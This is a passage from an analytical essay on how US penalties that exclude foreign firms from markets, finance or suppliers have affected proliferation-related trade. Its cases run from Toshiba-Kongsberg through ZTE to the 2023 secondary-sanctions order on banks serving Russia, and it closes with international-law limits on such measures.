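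The argument was mostly about the parent companies. Toshiba Corporation sold about $2.3 billion of electronics a year in the United States, and it hired an American law firm, which reported that nobody at the parent had known of the sale. Its American subsidiary's lawyer said in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* that when children misbehave, "We don't punish the parents or the siblings or the cousins." Wrubel agreed, arguing that American law does not usually hold a parent company liable for what a subsidiary did without its knowledge. This is a good argument against punishing the parent but a weaker one against threatening it, because only the parent had both the power to control Toshiba Machine and a large American business to protect.

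Several of Toshiba's largest American customers also lobbied against the ban. IBM, AT&T, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Motorola and Xerox were among the companies that would have lost a supplier. Apple said it bought the printer for its desktop publishing system only from Toshiba. Toshiba also employed about 4,000 people in the United States.

The Reagan administration objected that a mandatory penalty would invite retaliation and make allies less willing to tighten their controls. It also argued in position papers that exact rules would teach exporters how to avoid a penalty while continuing to sell, so vague standards and a severe possible punishment were better. A vague threat deters firms only if they believe the government will carry it out, and the administration had done little to convince them. It had held up the renewal of an export licence for a Toshiba subsidiary, audited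 the group's controls and tightened its review of defence contracts. A $100 million contract for Air Force portable computers was also on hold, according to Tech Monitor.

### What section 2443 imposed

Congress settled the dispute in section 2443 of the 1988 trade act, which it passed alongside the general law on CoCom violations. President Reagan put the section into effect for three years from 28 December 1988. The National Archives' *Executive Order 12661* (1988) shows how differently the section treated the subsidiaries and the parents.

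| Company | Role | Federal contracts | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine | Subsidiary that sold the milling machines | Barred | Barred |
| Kongsberg Trading | Subsidiary that sold the controllers | Barred | Barred |
| Toshiba Corporation | Parent | Barred | Allowed |
| Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk | Parent | Barred | Allowed |

Toshiba Corporation could therefore keep selling televisions, copiers and computers to American shops and businesses, so most of the $2.3 billion was safe. Apart from its federal contracts, it lost sales through shops on military bases under a separate provision, which exempted microwave ovens made in the United States, according to Justia's *Section 2410b*.

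The penalties on the Norwegian side had even less effect. Norway had announced the closure of Kongsberg Trading 20 months before the import ban began, so there was probably nothing left to ban. Its parent sold almost nothing in the United States except to the armed forces, and the law let the Secretary of Defense exempt defence goods, such as the parent's Penguin missile, which the US Navy wanted.

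Unlike the permanent weapons statutes, section 2443 gave the firms no chance to sign long contracts just before the penalty. Congress exempted Toshiba's contracts only if they were signed before 30 June 1987, 18 months before the ban began.

### The ban at the border

The import ban covered everything Toshiba Machine made, not just milling machines. In 1985 the owner of a car-parts plant in Canada had bought two of Toshiba Machine's injection moulding machines, which make plastic parts. When the plant closed, the owner wanted to move the machines to its factory in Tennessee. The company would have earned nothing from the move, but the owner still hired a Washington law firm to ask whether the ban applied.

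Customs replied in February 1991, eleven weeks after the first letter. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Toshiba-Kongsberg Sanctions; Contract or Binding Agreement Exception* (1991) held that the machines could enter the country because the exemption for old contracts had a clause for used goods. The clause applied if the importer was the machine's main user and the buyer and seller had carried out their written contract before 30 June 1987, even if the contract had no terms on delivery to the United States. If the owner had bought the machines in 1988, it could not have used this clause, even though importing them would still have earned Toshiba Machine nothing.

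A second ruling that year concerned goods that did earn the company money. Allied-Signal, an American manufacturer, needed bearings, seals, heaters and other Toshiba parts for its plastic-film machinery, and no other supplier could provide them because the design was proprietary. Customs allowed the shipments as spare parts in *Toshiba sanctions; importation of merchandise manufactured by Toshiba; spare parts exception* (1991). Allied-Signal had to file a signed declaration with each shipment and give customs a copy of the contract. The ban expired on 28 December 1991, but the U.S. Customs Service did not delete the rules until its *Removal of Toshiba Sanction Regulations* (1996).

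### Whether the machines made Soviet submarines quieter

A Pentagon official estimated in 1987 that the sale had advanced Soviet propellers by seven to ten years, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over the next 15 to 20 years to catch up. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that NATO could once hear a Soviet submarine from 200 miles away but could now hear it only from 10. King's College London found estimates of the damage ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to support a claim for compensation.

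The main dispute was whether Soviet submarines had grown quieter before the machines were running, in which case the machines could not have been the cause. American officials contradicted each other about this, as the Los Angeles Times noted at the time of the Tokyo convictions. A letter in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Sales and the Soviets* cited a Defense Department estimate that the Soviets could have started using such technology in 1981. That would undermine the case against the 1981 contracts, since the first two machines were in place only by the end of 1983. The letter explained the earlier date by saying that Toshiba had admitted selling the technology as early as 1974, which is hard to reconcile with the company's account that it refused an order in those years.

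Toshiba argued that another firm had supplied the Soviets first. Its staff said they saw milling machines from a French company, Forest Line, when they installed Toshiba's equipment in 1983. An American official replied that the submarines became quiet only after Toshiba's machines arrived. But officials were unsure which of Toshiba's machines mattered. According to Wrubel, they first blamed the nine-axis models, then decided that the Soviets were using those for aircraft carriers and making submarine propellers on the five-axis models. Soviet designers were also making their own progress, and one account described their new classes of submarine as 100 times quieter than the old ones.

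The machines very probably helped, since the Soviet navy paid well for them and used them. But nobody separated their contribution from that of better hulls, other suppliers and information from the Walker ring. Congress could punish the two firms without settling this question because section 2443 named them. Punishing them under the general law would have been much harder, because an official would have had to prove a "substantial enhancement" of Soviet capabilities.

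### What Toshiba and Japan changed

Toshiba Corporation began requiring its 300 or more subsidiaries to get its approval before selling strategic goods, The Christian Science Monitor reported. It also closed Toshiba Machine's communist-bloc sales section until it had controls in place. Japan hired more licensing officers and agreed to research submarine detection jointly with the United States.

Japan also began to punish other firms. The National Academies Press' *Punishment of Foreign Exchange Law COCOM-related Export Violations* (1990) lists five cases from 1988 and 1989. Japan barred Daikin from exporting to the communist bloc for six months because it had sold a restricted chemical to the Soviet Union. It barred a smaller company from exporting there for a year because the company had sent hafnium wire to East Germany in its employees' luggage.

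Toshiba made its main changes in 1987, more than a year before the American ban began, so the ban cannot have caused them. The threat from Congress probably caused much of the change, since it covered far more business than the eventual ban. But the raids, the resignations and public anger in Japan came in the same months, and no one can say what the threat alone would have achieved.

### Rockets, missiles and an arms maker's exports

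Later administrations relied on the general statutes rather than a new law for each firm. In May 1992 the United States imposed the missile penalty on Glavkosmos, the Russian state's space-marketing agency, and its customer, the Indian Space Research Organisation. Glavkosmos had agreed to sell India rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and the technology to make them. India replied that such engines made poor weapons because they take so long to fuel, but the Missile Technology Control Regime restricts rocket stages whatever their purpose. For two years neither agency could obtain American licences, win federal contracts or sell its products in the United States.

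Glavkosmos had hardly any American sales to lose, but Russia wanted to launch Western satellites and join the American space station. In 1993 the two governments reached a deal under which Russia dropped the technology transfer and sold India finished engines, while the United States opened part of the commercial launch market to Russian rockets. Russia therefore changed course in the hope of entering a new market. India developed its own engine, which first flew successfully in January 2014. In 1998 Washington listed Glavkosmos again, this time over help for Iran.

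China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which sells launches on Chinese rockets, also depended on American goodwill because many of the satellites it wanted to launch were American. The United States penalised it in 1991 over missile sales to Pakistan and lifted the penalty in 1992 after China promised to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines. It penalised the company again in 1993 and lifted that penalty in 1994 after another promise. Both promises came from the Chinese government, and the company did not have to show that it had changed anything.

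In June 2006 the Treasury blocked China Great Wall's assets under Executive Order 13382, saying the company had supplied Iran's missile programme. By then American export rules had closed most of the Western satellite market to Chinese rockets, so the company had fewer sales to lose. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2008 after the company set up a programme to prevent further dealings with Iran. This was more useful than the earlier promises, because the company itself had to act and American officials could check what it had done.

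Norinco is the closest case to a pure test of an import ban. It is a Chinese state arms maker that also exported civilian goods, and its American sales were estimated at the time at $100 million a year or more. In May 2003 the State Department found that Norinco had contributed to Iran's missile programme and barred imports of its products for two years under Executive Order 12938. Norinco denied the charge. The American market was a small part of its business.

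The State Department penalised Norinco again over Iran in 2004 and 2005. GAO found that officials often took years to act under the Iran legislation, so these penalties may have been for sales that Norinco made before the import ban. The public record does not include the dates of those sales, so it is not possible to tell from it whether losing the American market changed Norinco's conduct.

Li Fangwei, a Chinese dealer also known as Karl Lee, sold metals and missile parts to Iran. The US Treasury blocked his company, LIMMT, in 2006, and Manhattan prosecutors charged him in 2009. In 2014 federal prosecutors also charged him, the State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest, and the Treasury blocked eight more of his companies. Prosecutors said he had used new company names to hide his involvement in about 165 payments in US dollars, worth more than $8.5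 million in total, since the Treasury blocked LIMMT.

Li had no American customers to lose, so an import ban could not have hurt him. But he used dollars, and prosecutors seized about $6.9 million from accounts that his companies' foreign banks held in the United States, which probably cost him more than any other American action. He still seems to have continued trading for years, and banks mainly learned from each new listing which of his company names to refuse.

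The targets of the INKSNA penalties of 22 January 2026 resemble Li. The US Department of State named a North Korean citizen, Ch'oe Ch'o'l-min, and five organisations: North Korea's Second Academy of Natural Science Foreign Affairs Bureau, Exptrans in Lebanon, Futech in China, International Biotechnology Services in the United Arab Emirates and JS Research in South Korea. Besides losing federal contracts and new export licences, they may not receive American aid or buy American arms for two years. The penalties also cover the organisations' successors and subsidiaries.

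The notice omits what each of them supplied, to whom, and when. It is too early to judge their later conduct, and outsiders can't check whether a company has stopped a trade that the government hasn't described.

### Two banks and an arms-procurement agency

Banco Delta Asia, a small family-owned bank in Macau, suffered most of its losses before any penalty took effect. In September 2005 the Treasury called it a "primary money laundering concern" and proposed to bar it from correspondent accounts at American banks. The Treasury alleged that it had handled counterfeit currency and other illicit money for North Korea. Customers withdrew about a third of its deposits within days. Macau's government took over the bank and froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts.

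The bank ended its North Korean business and promised better controls, but the Treasury made the ban final in 2007 and did not withdraw it until 2020. The pressure on North Korea had mixed results. North Korea boycotted talks on its nuclear programme for over a year and tested a bomb in October 2006. It shut down its main reactor in July 2007, after it got its money back. Acting against the bank was an effective way to reach North Korea's money, but Washington had to give up that pressure to obtain the agreement.

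On the same day in July 2012, the Treasury barred China's Bank of Kunlun and Iraq's Elaf Islamic Bank from correspondent accounts in the United States, accusing both of handling large transactions for Iranian banks under sanctions. Elaf cut its ties with the Iranian bank it had served, and the Treasury lifted the penalty in May 2013. Kunlun remained one of China's main channels for payments to Iran.

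Kunlun could do this because it belonged to the state oil company, which had other banks for its dollar business. A bank that already deals mainly in yuan and euros has little to fear from losing access to dollars, and may gain customers because other banks are afraid to compete. After the United States reimposed its sanctions on Iran in 2018, Kunlun did restrict the payments it would accept, possibly because its owner worried about penalties on the wider group, which had far more to lose abroad.

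In December 2020 the United States sanctioned a buyer instead of a supplier, the Turkish government's arms-procurement agency, because Turkey had bought Russia's S-400 air-defence missiles. The State Department acted under the law on dealings with Russia's defence sector. The agency lost access to new American export licences and to most large loans from American banks, and the department blocked the assets of the agency's head and three other officials. Turkey had already lost its place in the F-35 fighter programme in 2019.

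Turkey still had its S-400 missiles at the end of 2025. Its president had made the purchase a matter of sovereignty, and an agency that buys weapons on his behalf could not reverse it. The penalty probably worked better as a warning to other governments considering the same missiles than as pressure on Turkey, though India began receiving S-400s in 2021 and the United States did not penalise it.

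### ZTE and the loss of supplies

The Chinese phone and network company ZTE shows how much faster a firm can collapse when it loses its suppliers. In 2017 it admitted illegally shipping American equipment to Iran and agreed to pay up to $1.19 billion. The settlement included a seven-year ban on receiving American exports, which the Commerce Department suspended on condition that ZTE comply with the settlement. In April 2018 the department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and put the ban into effect.

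ZTE's phones relied on Qualcomm chips and Google software, and its network equipment also needed American parts. On 9 May, less than four weeks after the order, ZTE announced that its main operations had ceased. The order did not stop Americans from buying ZTE's phones. ZTE was then the fourth-largest smartphone seller in the United States, and an import ban would have ended those sales but left its sales elsewhere intact.

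President Trump then intervened, partly at the request of China's president, Xi Jinping. In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and pay for ten years of monitoring by compliance monitors chosen by the Commerce Department. The department lifted the ban in July. The terms were harsh, but other large firms learned from the episode that their government might be able to negotiate a rescue. Many Chinese companies probably decided because of the episode to look for suppliers outside the United States, as Huawei later had to do.

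### Which firms changed course

| Target and year | Conduct | Main penalty | What it could lose | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba, 1987–91 | Propeller machines for the Soviet Union | Import ban on the subsidiary; procurement ban on both companies | $2.3 billion a year under the Senate's plan, far less under the final law | New controls before the ban began |
| Kongsberg, 1987–91 | Controllers for the machines | The same | Very little except defence sales | Its government closed the subsidiary |
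| Glavkosmos, 1992 | Rocket technology for India | Import, procurement and licence bans | Few sales, but a share of future launches | Dropped the technology transfer; listed again in 1998 |
| China Great Wall, 1991–2008 | Missile sales to Pakistan, then Iran | Missile penalties, then blocking | Launches of American satellites | Compliance programme by 2008 |
| Norinco, 2003 | Help for Iran's missiles | Import ban | Perhaps $100 million a year | Penalised again; dates of sales unknown |
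| Li Fangwei, 2006–14 | Missile materials for Iran | Blocking and criminal charges | Dollar payments | Continued under new names |
| Banco Delta Asia, 2005 | North Korean accounts | Loss of correspondent accounts | Deposits and dollar business | Ended its North Korean business |
| Elaf, 2012 | Services to an Iranian bank | Loss of correspondent accounts | Dollar business | Cut ties within a year |
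| Bank of Kunlun, 2012 | Services to Iranian banks | Loss of correspondent accounts | Almost nothing | Continued |
| Turkey's procurement agency, 2020 | Purchase of Russian missiles | Loss of licences and loans | American parts and finance | Turkey kept the missiles |
| ZTE, 2018 | Broke its settlement over sales to Iran | Export denial | Most of its operations | New management and monitors |
| Six INKSNA targets, 2026 | Weapons-related transfers, details unpublished | Procurement and licence bans | Probably little | Too early to know |

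The firms that changed course had a business worth saving and could save it by taking a specific step. Elaf could drop one customer, and ZTE could pay a fine and dismiss its managers. Kunlun and Li had built their business around the forbidden trade, so they would have lost more by complying than they did from the penalty. Turkey's agency had plenty to lose, but it had no authority to reverse the decision.

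Whether the loss reached the people who made the decision mattered more than its size. The small group of managers who approved the Leningrad sale worked for a company with modest American sales, and its parent, which had a large American business, apparently knew nothing about the sale. The threat from Congress gave the parent a reason to watch its subsidiaries. In China Great Wall's case, years of promises between governments achieved less than a blocking order that made the company itself responsible for getting the order lifted.

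Only some of these penalties closed the American market to a firm's products, and those cases offer little evidence about whether losing American customers leads a firm to give up a forbidden trade. Toshiba Machine had stopped selling to the Soviet bloc before its ban began, Glavkosmos had almost no American sales, and the dates of Norinco's later dealings are unknown.

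## Whether exclusion changes what suppliers do

Case histories cannot show how often exclusion works, because almost all of them concern firms that officials caught and named. Broader studies measure different outcomes and often count all of them as success. A penalty might make the listed firm stop selling, deter firms that nobody has listed, push the firm's government to tighten its own controls, or slow the weapons programme. One of these can happen without the others. A firm can stop selling while the programme buys the same part from a competitor, and higher prices can delay a programme by two years even if no supplier stops selling to it.

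| Outcome | Evidence for it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The listed firm stops | No later sales in its name | The owner may trade under another name |
| Other firms are deterred | Fewer forbidden sales by unlisted firms after a threat | They may never have wanted the business |
| The firm's government tightens its controls | New laws, refused licences, prosecutions | Officials may not enforce the law, or may have planned it anyway |
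| The weapons programme slows | Delays, higher costs, worse parts | The programme may have had trouble of its own |

### Listed firms, their governments and their customers

The U.S. State Department (2005) wrote that the United States had tried "with little success" to dissuade North Korea and Iran from spreading missile technology. It penalised organisations in North Korea and Moldova in 2002 and again in 2003, when it also penalised others in China, Iran and Macedonia. So suppliers in North Korea and Moldova were still trading, although a list of countries does not show whether any single firm had stopped.

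Speier, Chow and Starr studied American penalties on foreign suppliers in RAND's *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2001), after a backlash in the mid-1990s against unilateral sanctions in general. They compared what the laws required at each step, reviewed how the United States had applied them, and looked for changes that Congress or the president could make. This method is good at finding faults in the procedure, such as a step where cases get stuck, but it measures deterrence poorly because a firm that turned down a sale does not appear in a history of penalties.

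Most statistical studies treat a dispute between two countries as the unit of analysis. Shambaugh's *States, Firms, and Power* analysed 66 American sanctions episodes since 1949 and added case studies of the energy, computer and telecommunications industries in the 1980s and of penalties on foreign companies. Shambaugh asked what gives a state power over a foreign firm, which is close to the question here. But 66 episodes leave few cases of each type of penalty, and an episode can count as a success because a government gave way even if its firms carried on as before.

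China tightened its export controls without ending its missile trade, and American pressure may have changed the form of that trade more than the amount. In November 2000 the Clinton administration agreed to waive missile penalties and resume processing licences for satellite launches, and in August 2002 China published rules on missile exports. The Congressional Research Service (2002) acknowledged that China had taken some steps since 1991, but reported that American intelligence still called it a "key supplier". It also described a shift toward ambiguous technical aid, which is harder to detect than shipments of missile parts and harder to prove against a particular company.

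*Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences* argues more hopefully that countries that keep up ordinary trade with a state under American sanctions may still send it fewer dual-use goods, because their governments enforce export controls more strictly and their firms see more risk in the sales. Trade figures show only the combined result, but how long a decline lasts depends on which cause is behind it. A cautious firm may resume selling as soon as it stops believing the threat, whereas a licensing office will probably keep enforcing the controls.

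The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), written for Congress, concluded that export controls cannot completely block weapons programmes but can make them more expensive and give diplomacy more time. Exclusion would have the same kind of effect if it removed a good supplier. The length of the delay would depend on which suppliers remained. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, described a steady increase in suppliers that were poor or less developed, above all North Korea, which had learned to build missiles and then exported them. Such suppliers have no American sales to lose. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* went further, arguing that stricter enforcement among members of the Missile Technology Control Regime would mainly raise the profits of sellers outside the regime.

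### Why the list of penalised firms misleads

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that American sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible, but have failed to stop programmes that were already running. In his account, states that depend on the United States have the most to lose, so they don't start. Those that do start mostly have little to lose, so they carry on when the United States punishes them. Sanctions therefore have a poor record even though the threat of them deters other states. Miller tested the argument on countries from 1950 to 2000, on a set of American sanctions episodes, and on the programmes of South Korea and Taiwan.

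The targets Miller studied are states, not firms. A government deciding whether to build a bomb weighs its alliances and its survival, and the United States can threaten to withdraw military protection as well as trade, whereas a toolmaker weighs one order against its other orders. Miller's findings therefore don't directly show how many toolmakers turn down a sale, but the flaw he found in the record applies to toolmakers too.

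Suppose a missile programme makes an offer to 100 firms. Eighty of them sell heavily in America and decline, while the other 20 sell nothing there and accept. Officials catch and list ten of the 20, and nine of those keep supplying the programme. Anyone who studies only the listed firms will conclude that the penalty works one time in ten. But if the 80 declined because they feared losing the American market, the threat of exclusion prevented four-fifths of the sales.

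The listings would look the same if the 80 firms had declined for other reasons, such as disliking the customer, fearing their own country's police or being too busy. An official defending the policy can always claim that it deterred firms nobody can see. Researchers who study disputes between states have partly solved this problem by recording threats as well as penalties, and they find that many targets give in to the threat alone. A similar record for firms would be hard to build because American officials usually warn the firm's government in private.

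The listings can also make a penalty look more effective than it was. If four of the ten listed firms never appear in the records again, a researcher might count all four as having stopped, but the owners of two may have registered new companies. In Hong Kong, businesses known as company secretaries set up companies for clients and often lend them an address. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in 2024 by requiring licences for shipments to certain addresses, whichever company is registered there. It began with Russia's procurement networks and later extended the policy to Iran's, covering 18 addresses in Hong Kong and one in Turkey, according to the Wisconsin Project, which tracks weapons suppliers. The policy suggests that officials had stopped trusting company names, and researchers who count names should be wary of them too.

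The missing threats lead to an underestimate of how many other firms the penalty deterred, and the changed names lead to an overestimate of how many listed firms stopped. These errors do not cancel out because they concern different outcomes.

CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) noted that deterrence also depends on a state believing that it will escape sanctions if it holds back, and that people often overlook this condition. The condition is easy to meet for a firm that has to refuse one order, but harder for a bank that handles thousands of payments a day and cannot tell which of them paid for a missile part.

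### Suppliers who step in

When cautious firms leave a market, those that stay can charge more, and Bryan Early built much of his research on this. In *Trading with Sanctioned States*, he asked whether commerce or security better explains how third countries respond to sanctions, and proposed that businesses with an interest in the trade push their governments toward one side or the other. He later found that America's closest allies often did the most to undermine its sanctions by trading with the target. An ally has ports, banks and good relations with both sides, and can expect Washington to be reluctant to punish it.

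*Bystander on the Fence* (2026) models a similar idea mathematically, with three players: a coalition that imposes sanctions, a target, and a bystander that sets its trade policy in its own interest. The model treats India and China together as the bystander in the dispute over Russian oil. The authors expect bystanders to matter in future disputes too, because world trade is now spread more widely among countries. However, their bystander is a government buying oil, and a company selling bearings to an arms factory has much more to fear from being named.

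The most direct evidence on firms comes from shipment records in neutral countries. *To Comply or Not to Comply* found that domestic firms in those countries increased their exports of sanctioned goods to Russia. Firms that sold more to the sanctioning countries complied more, which is consistent with sales leverage. The firms that rerouted sanctioned products to Russia were those that bought more of their inputs from the sanctioning countries.

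That last result seems to count against putting more faith in supply leverage, but it makes sense. A trader needs access to Western goods to reroute them, and nobody had yet threatened most of these traders with losing that access. ZTE, by contrast, collapsed because the Commerce Department cut it off specifically. The study does not prove that having American customers made firms comply. A company with large Western sales may also have better lawyers, foreign shareholders and a brand to protect, and the records miss mislabelled goods.

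### The threat to foreign banks in December 2023

The best recent test of a threat of exclusion is President Biden's Executive Order 14114 of 22 December 2023, because it arrived suddenly and applied to banks in many countries at once. Foreign banks that served Russia's military industry risked losing their correspondent accounts and having their assets blocked. Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024) noted that the order targeted conduct wholly outside the United States and covered indirect involvement, such as helping a customer with its own dealings. A bank could be penalised whether it acted "knowingly or unknowingly", according to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024).

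By 2023 Russia had rebuilt much of the supply it lost in 2022. Makarin, Nigmatulina and their co-authors (2025) found in Russian customs data that imports of banned products from the countries that had banned them fell by 55%. Total imports of those products fell by only 27% through 2023, because other countries supplied part of what was missing. Imports of the goods that mattered most for weapons fell even less. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE 2024) counted $8.77 billion of "priority battlefield goods" entering Russia in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions.

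Payments then began to fail. From the start of March 2024, Chinese and Turkish banks examined Russian transactions more closely or avoided them altogether, according to UAWire's *Turkey and China scale back trade with Russia amid sanction fears*. The article also noted that Russia took only about 3% of China's exports. Wally Adeyemo, the deputy Treasury secretary, said that Russia's financial flows with Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan had declined since the order (Psaledakis, Lawder and Shalal, in *Exclusive-Treasury says US warning to banks slows Russia financial flows*). He was judging his own department's policy, but he had bank reports that outsiders cannot see.

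Trade also fell. Turkey exported $4.16 billion of goods to Russia in the first half of 2024, 28.3% less than a year earlier, according to official Turkish figures in Charter 97's *Turkey Blocks Exports To Russia*. The decline in June alone was almost 30%, so Turkish exporters had not found a way around the problem after six months. These figures cover all goods, not just sensitive ones. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 27/2024* (2024), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, found that Russian imports of many high-priority goods had begun to decline in the preceding months, as monitoring of the sanctions increased.

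Other things could have caused the decline. Turkish exports to Russia had boomed after the invasion, and some of the boom might have faded anyway. EconPol's *Russia Monitor* (2024) gives a good reason to attribute the decline to payments. Russian imports surged at the end of 2023 and then fell, even though strong domestic demand and the rouble's rise in real terms would normally have increased them. A cleaner test would compare exporters whose banks did a lot of business in dollars to those whose banks did none.

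The Treasury seems to have penalised no foreign bank under the order until January 2025, when it blocked Keremet Bank in Kyrgyzstan. But the order probably had its greatest effect in 2024, so the list of penalised banks is a poor measure of that effect.

### How much came by another route

Russia no longer publishes detailed trade statistics, so researchers use its trading partners' records of exports to Russia, known as mirror statistics. Korhonen and Simola (2024) used them in *High-priority battlefield items and television sets* to track Russia's shift away from suppliers in sanctioning countries. Mirror statistics record the destination the exporter declared. If a Chinese company sends microchips to Kazakhstan and a truck takes them on to Russia, China's figures show a sale to Kazakhstan, and the decline in sales to Russia looks larger than it was.

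Exporters got around the sanctions on Russia on some scale. B4Ukraine, a coalition of campaign groups, found that Russia's direct imports from China and Hong Kong levelled off from 2023 while Chinese exports to Kazakhstan rose steeply, and asked whether the risk of secondary sanctions had pushed some trade onto indirect routes. The levelling off began before the December order, so the order cannot explain all of it. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) describes a simpler method, in which an exporter declares that goods will cross Russia to a neighbouring country and they never arrive. Exporters also seem to have declared sanctioned goods as similar goods that were exempt.

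Some estimates of rerouting are very large. JAMnews' *Chip up the sleeve* reported a calculation by the newspaper Novaya-Europe that exports of Western goods to neutral and Russia-friendly countries had grown by an unexplained $133 billion, enough to replace everything Russia had lost. The increase would fully replace those losses only if all the extra goods went on to Russia. Some surely stayed in Kazakhstan or Turkey, where buyers had also lost Russian suppliers and had their own demand for goods such as cars.

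Total trade between Russia and China recovered from the trouble of that spring. It reached a record $254 billion in 2024, up from $146.9 billion in 2021 (The Moscow Times, 2025), but Russia was getting less for its money.

### What Russia paid

In a later study, Korhonen and Simola calculated that prices of export-controlled goods shipped from China to Russia rose by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods shipped elsewhere. Turkish sellers raised prices for sanctioned goods by 25% to 55% compared with their other exports, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*.

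Ball bearings, which go into almost every vehicle and engine, are an example. Between 2021 and 2024, Russia's spending on Chinese bearings rose by 76% but the quantity it received fell by 13%, so each unit cost about twice as much (1.76 ÷ 0.87 = 2.02). A Western official quoted by Charter 97 (2025) said that an 80% rise in price "almost halves the volume" Russia can buy. That is right for a fixed budget, which buys 56% as much at 1.8 times the price. Russia's volume fell by only 13% because it increased its budget, and it could not spend that extra money on other things, such as shells.

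The quality of Russia's imports may have fallen too. EconPol found that Russia had turned to lower-quality suppliers in China, Turkey and Kazakhstan for its high-priority goods. Lower-quality bearings wear out sooner, so counting units understates the loss.

Some of the extra money covered higher costs for transport, insurance and roundabout payments. CEPII (2025), a French economics institute, estimated that Russian import prices rose by 12% after the invasion, and attributed this mainly to higher margins for suppliers in countries that had not imposed sanctions. The figure is lower than the others because it covers Russia's imports in general. A source close to the Russian government complained to Reuters that China sometimes stopped payments and sometimes took advantage, and that "sometimes it's outright robbery".

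High prices help slow the weapons programme, but they also make suppliers harder to deter. A firm that would refuse a forbidden deal for a profit of $20 million might accept it for $40 million. Each cautious firm that leaves makes the trade more profitable for the rest, until only those with very little to lose in Western markets remain. The price studies compare 2021 with 2024, so they measure the combined effect of all the sanctions and cannot separate the effect of the order on banks from that of the earlier export controls.

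Jiao examined individual transactions and found that financial measures significantly reduced trade, separately from the bans on goods. The measures were the exclusion of Russian banks from SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments, and the departure of Western banks from Russia. They affected Russian banks, whereas the December order threatened foreign banks, but both make it harder for a willing seller to get paid.

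### What the caution costs

Most of the trade Turkey lost in 2024 was probably lawful. JAMnews reported that by that year major banks in China, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey had stopped accepting direct payments from Russian businesses, which would include payments for tomatoes as well as machine tools. Lawyers call this over-compliance, which means refusing lawful business for fear of making a mistake.

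A bank has good reason to refuse even payments that are almost certainly harmless. Suppose it would earn $500 on a payment from Russia, its dollar business is worth $2 billion, and there is one chance in a million that it would lose that business by handling the payment. The expected loss is $2,000, four times the fee, so the bank refuses. Checking the customer would reduce the risk, but it might cost more than $500. The order gave banks more reason to refuse by covering those that acted unknowingly, because even a careful bank could not be sure it was safe.

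After the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, European companies gave up their Iranian business, although the EU still supported the agreement and nobody had found Iran in breach of it at the time. According to KSE (2025), the companies could not risk losing access to the dollar. In early 2019 the EU set up a separate payment channel, INSTEX, but it did not succeed. This threat was very effective from Washington's point of view, but it did not distinguish between a company selling centrifuge parts and one selling lawful goods. A firm that loses its lawful trade along with its forbidden trade has less reason to keep the two separate.

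Sanctions also do some harm to the United States later. After the sanctions of 2014, lenders to Russia moved from dollars toward euros, even for unsanctioned Russian companies. GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership* warned that threats to foreign banks would speed up such moves, and observed that the larger developing economies were still increasing their trade with Russia several months after the order. Its evidence for that increase was Russian sales of oil, gas and coal, which are a weak measure of whether arms factories could buy parts.

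Switching payments out of dollars gives less protection than it seems to. Russia and China now settle most of their trade in yuan and roubles, yet Chinese banks still refused Russian customers in 2024, because the American order threatened the banks' own dollar accounts whatever currency the customers used. A bank is safe only if it has no dollar business to lose, like Bank of Kunlun. More such banks can be set up, though slowly, and each one weakens future American threats.

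The results from Russia may not carry over to other cases. Itskhoki and Ribakova (2024) stressed that enforcement separates sanctions on paper from sanctions in practice, and many governments helped the United States against Russia. CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem* reports that 17% of listings under the US Russia programme named people or companies that were neither Russian nor in Russia, mostly in China, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey. Russia's main technology suppliers had been the sanctioning countries, which accepted the loss of trade. Cuba, by contrast, bought an average of $463 million a year in sensitive goods from the euro area from 2021 to 2025, against $290 million from China. To cut off those supplies, Washington would have to threaten firms in allied countries whose governments oppose the policy.

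## International law, blocking laws and retaliation

A government whose firm is barred from a foreign market can argue that the penalty is illegal, forbid its own companies to comply with the penalty, or retaliate. The legal argument is usually the weakest of the three, because international law leaves states largely free to choose their trading partners.

### The freedom to stop trading

Nicaragua tested that freedom in the 1980s. It sued the United States mainly for attacking its ports and arming rebels, but it also complained that Washington had withdrawn aid, cut its sugar quota and imposed a trade embargo. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* that the economic measures did not break the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. The Court held that a state may stop trading with another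 whenever it likes, unless a treaty or some other specific obligation prevents it.

The United States and Nicaragua had signed a treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation in 1956, and the International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to three that the US embargo and attacks had defeated the treaty's purpose. The treaty allowed measures "necessary to protect" essential security interests. The Court did not accept that the embargo was necessary, since the United States had criticised the same Nicaraguan policies for four years without imposing one. But it doubted that customary law forbids merely unfriendly acts.

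Iran used a similar treaty from 1955 to challenge the sanctions the United States reimposed in 2018, as the Cambridge International Law Journal describes. Washington then gave notice that it was ending the treaty. The United States still has such treaties with Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, but not with China. These treaties typically forbid either country from banning the other's products unless it bans the same products from all other countries, with an exception for security. The government of an allied toolmaker could therefore cite a treaty, while China would have to rely on trade law.

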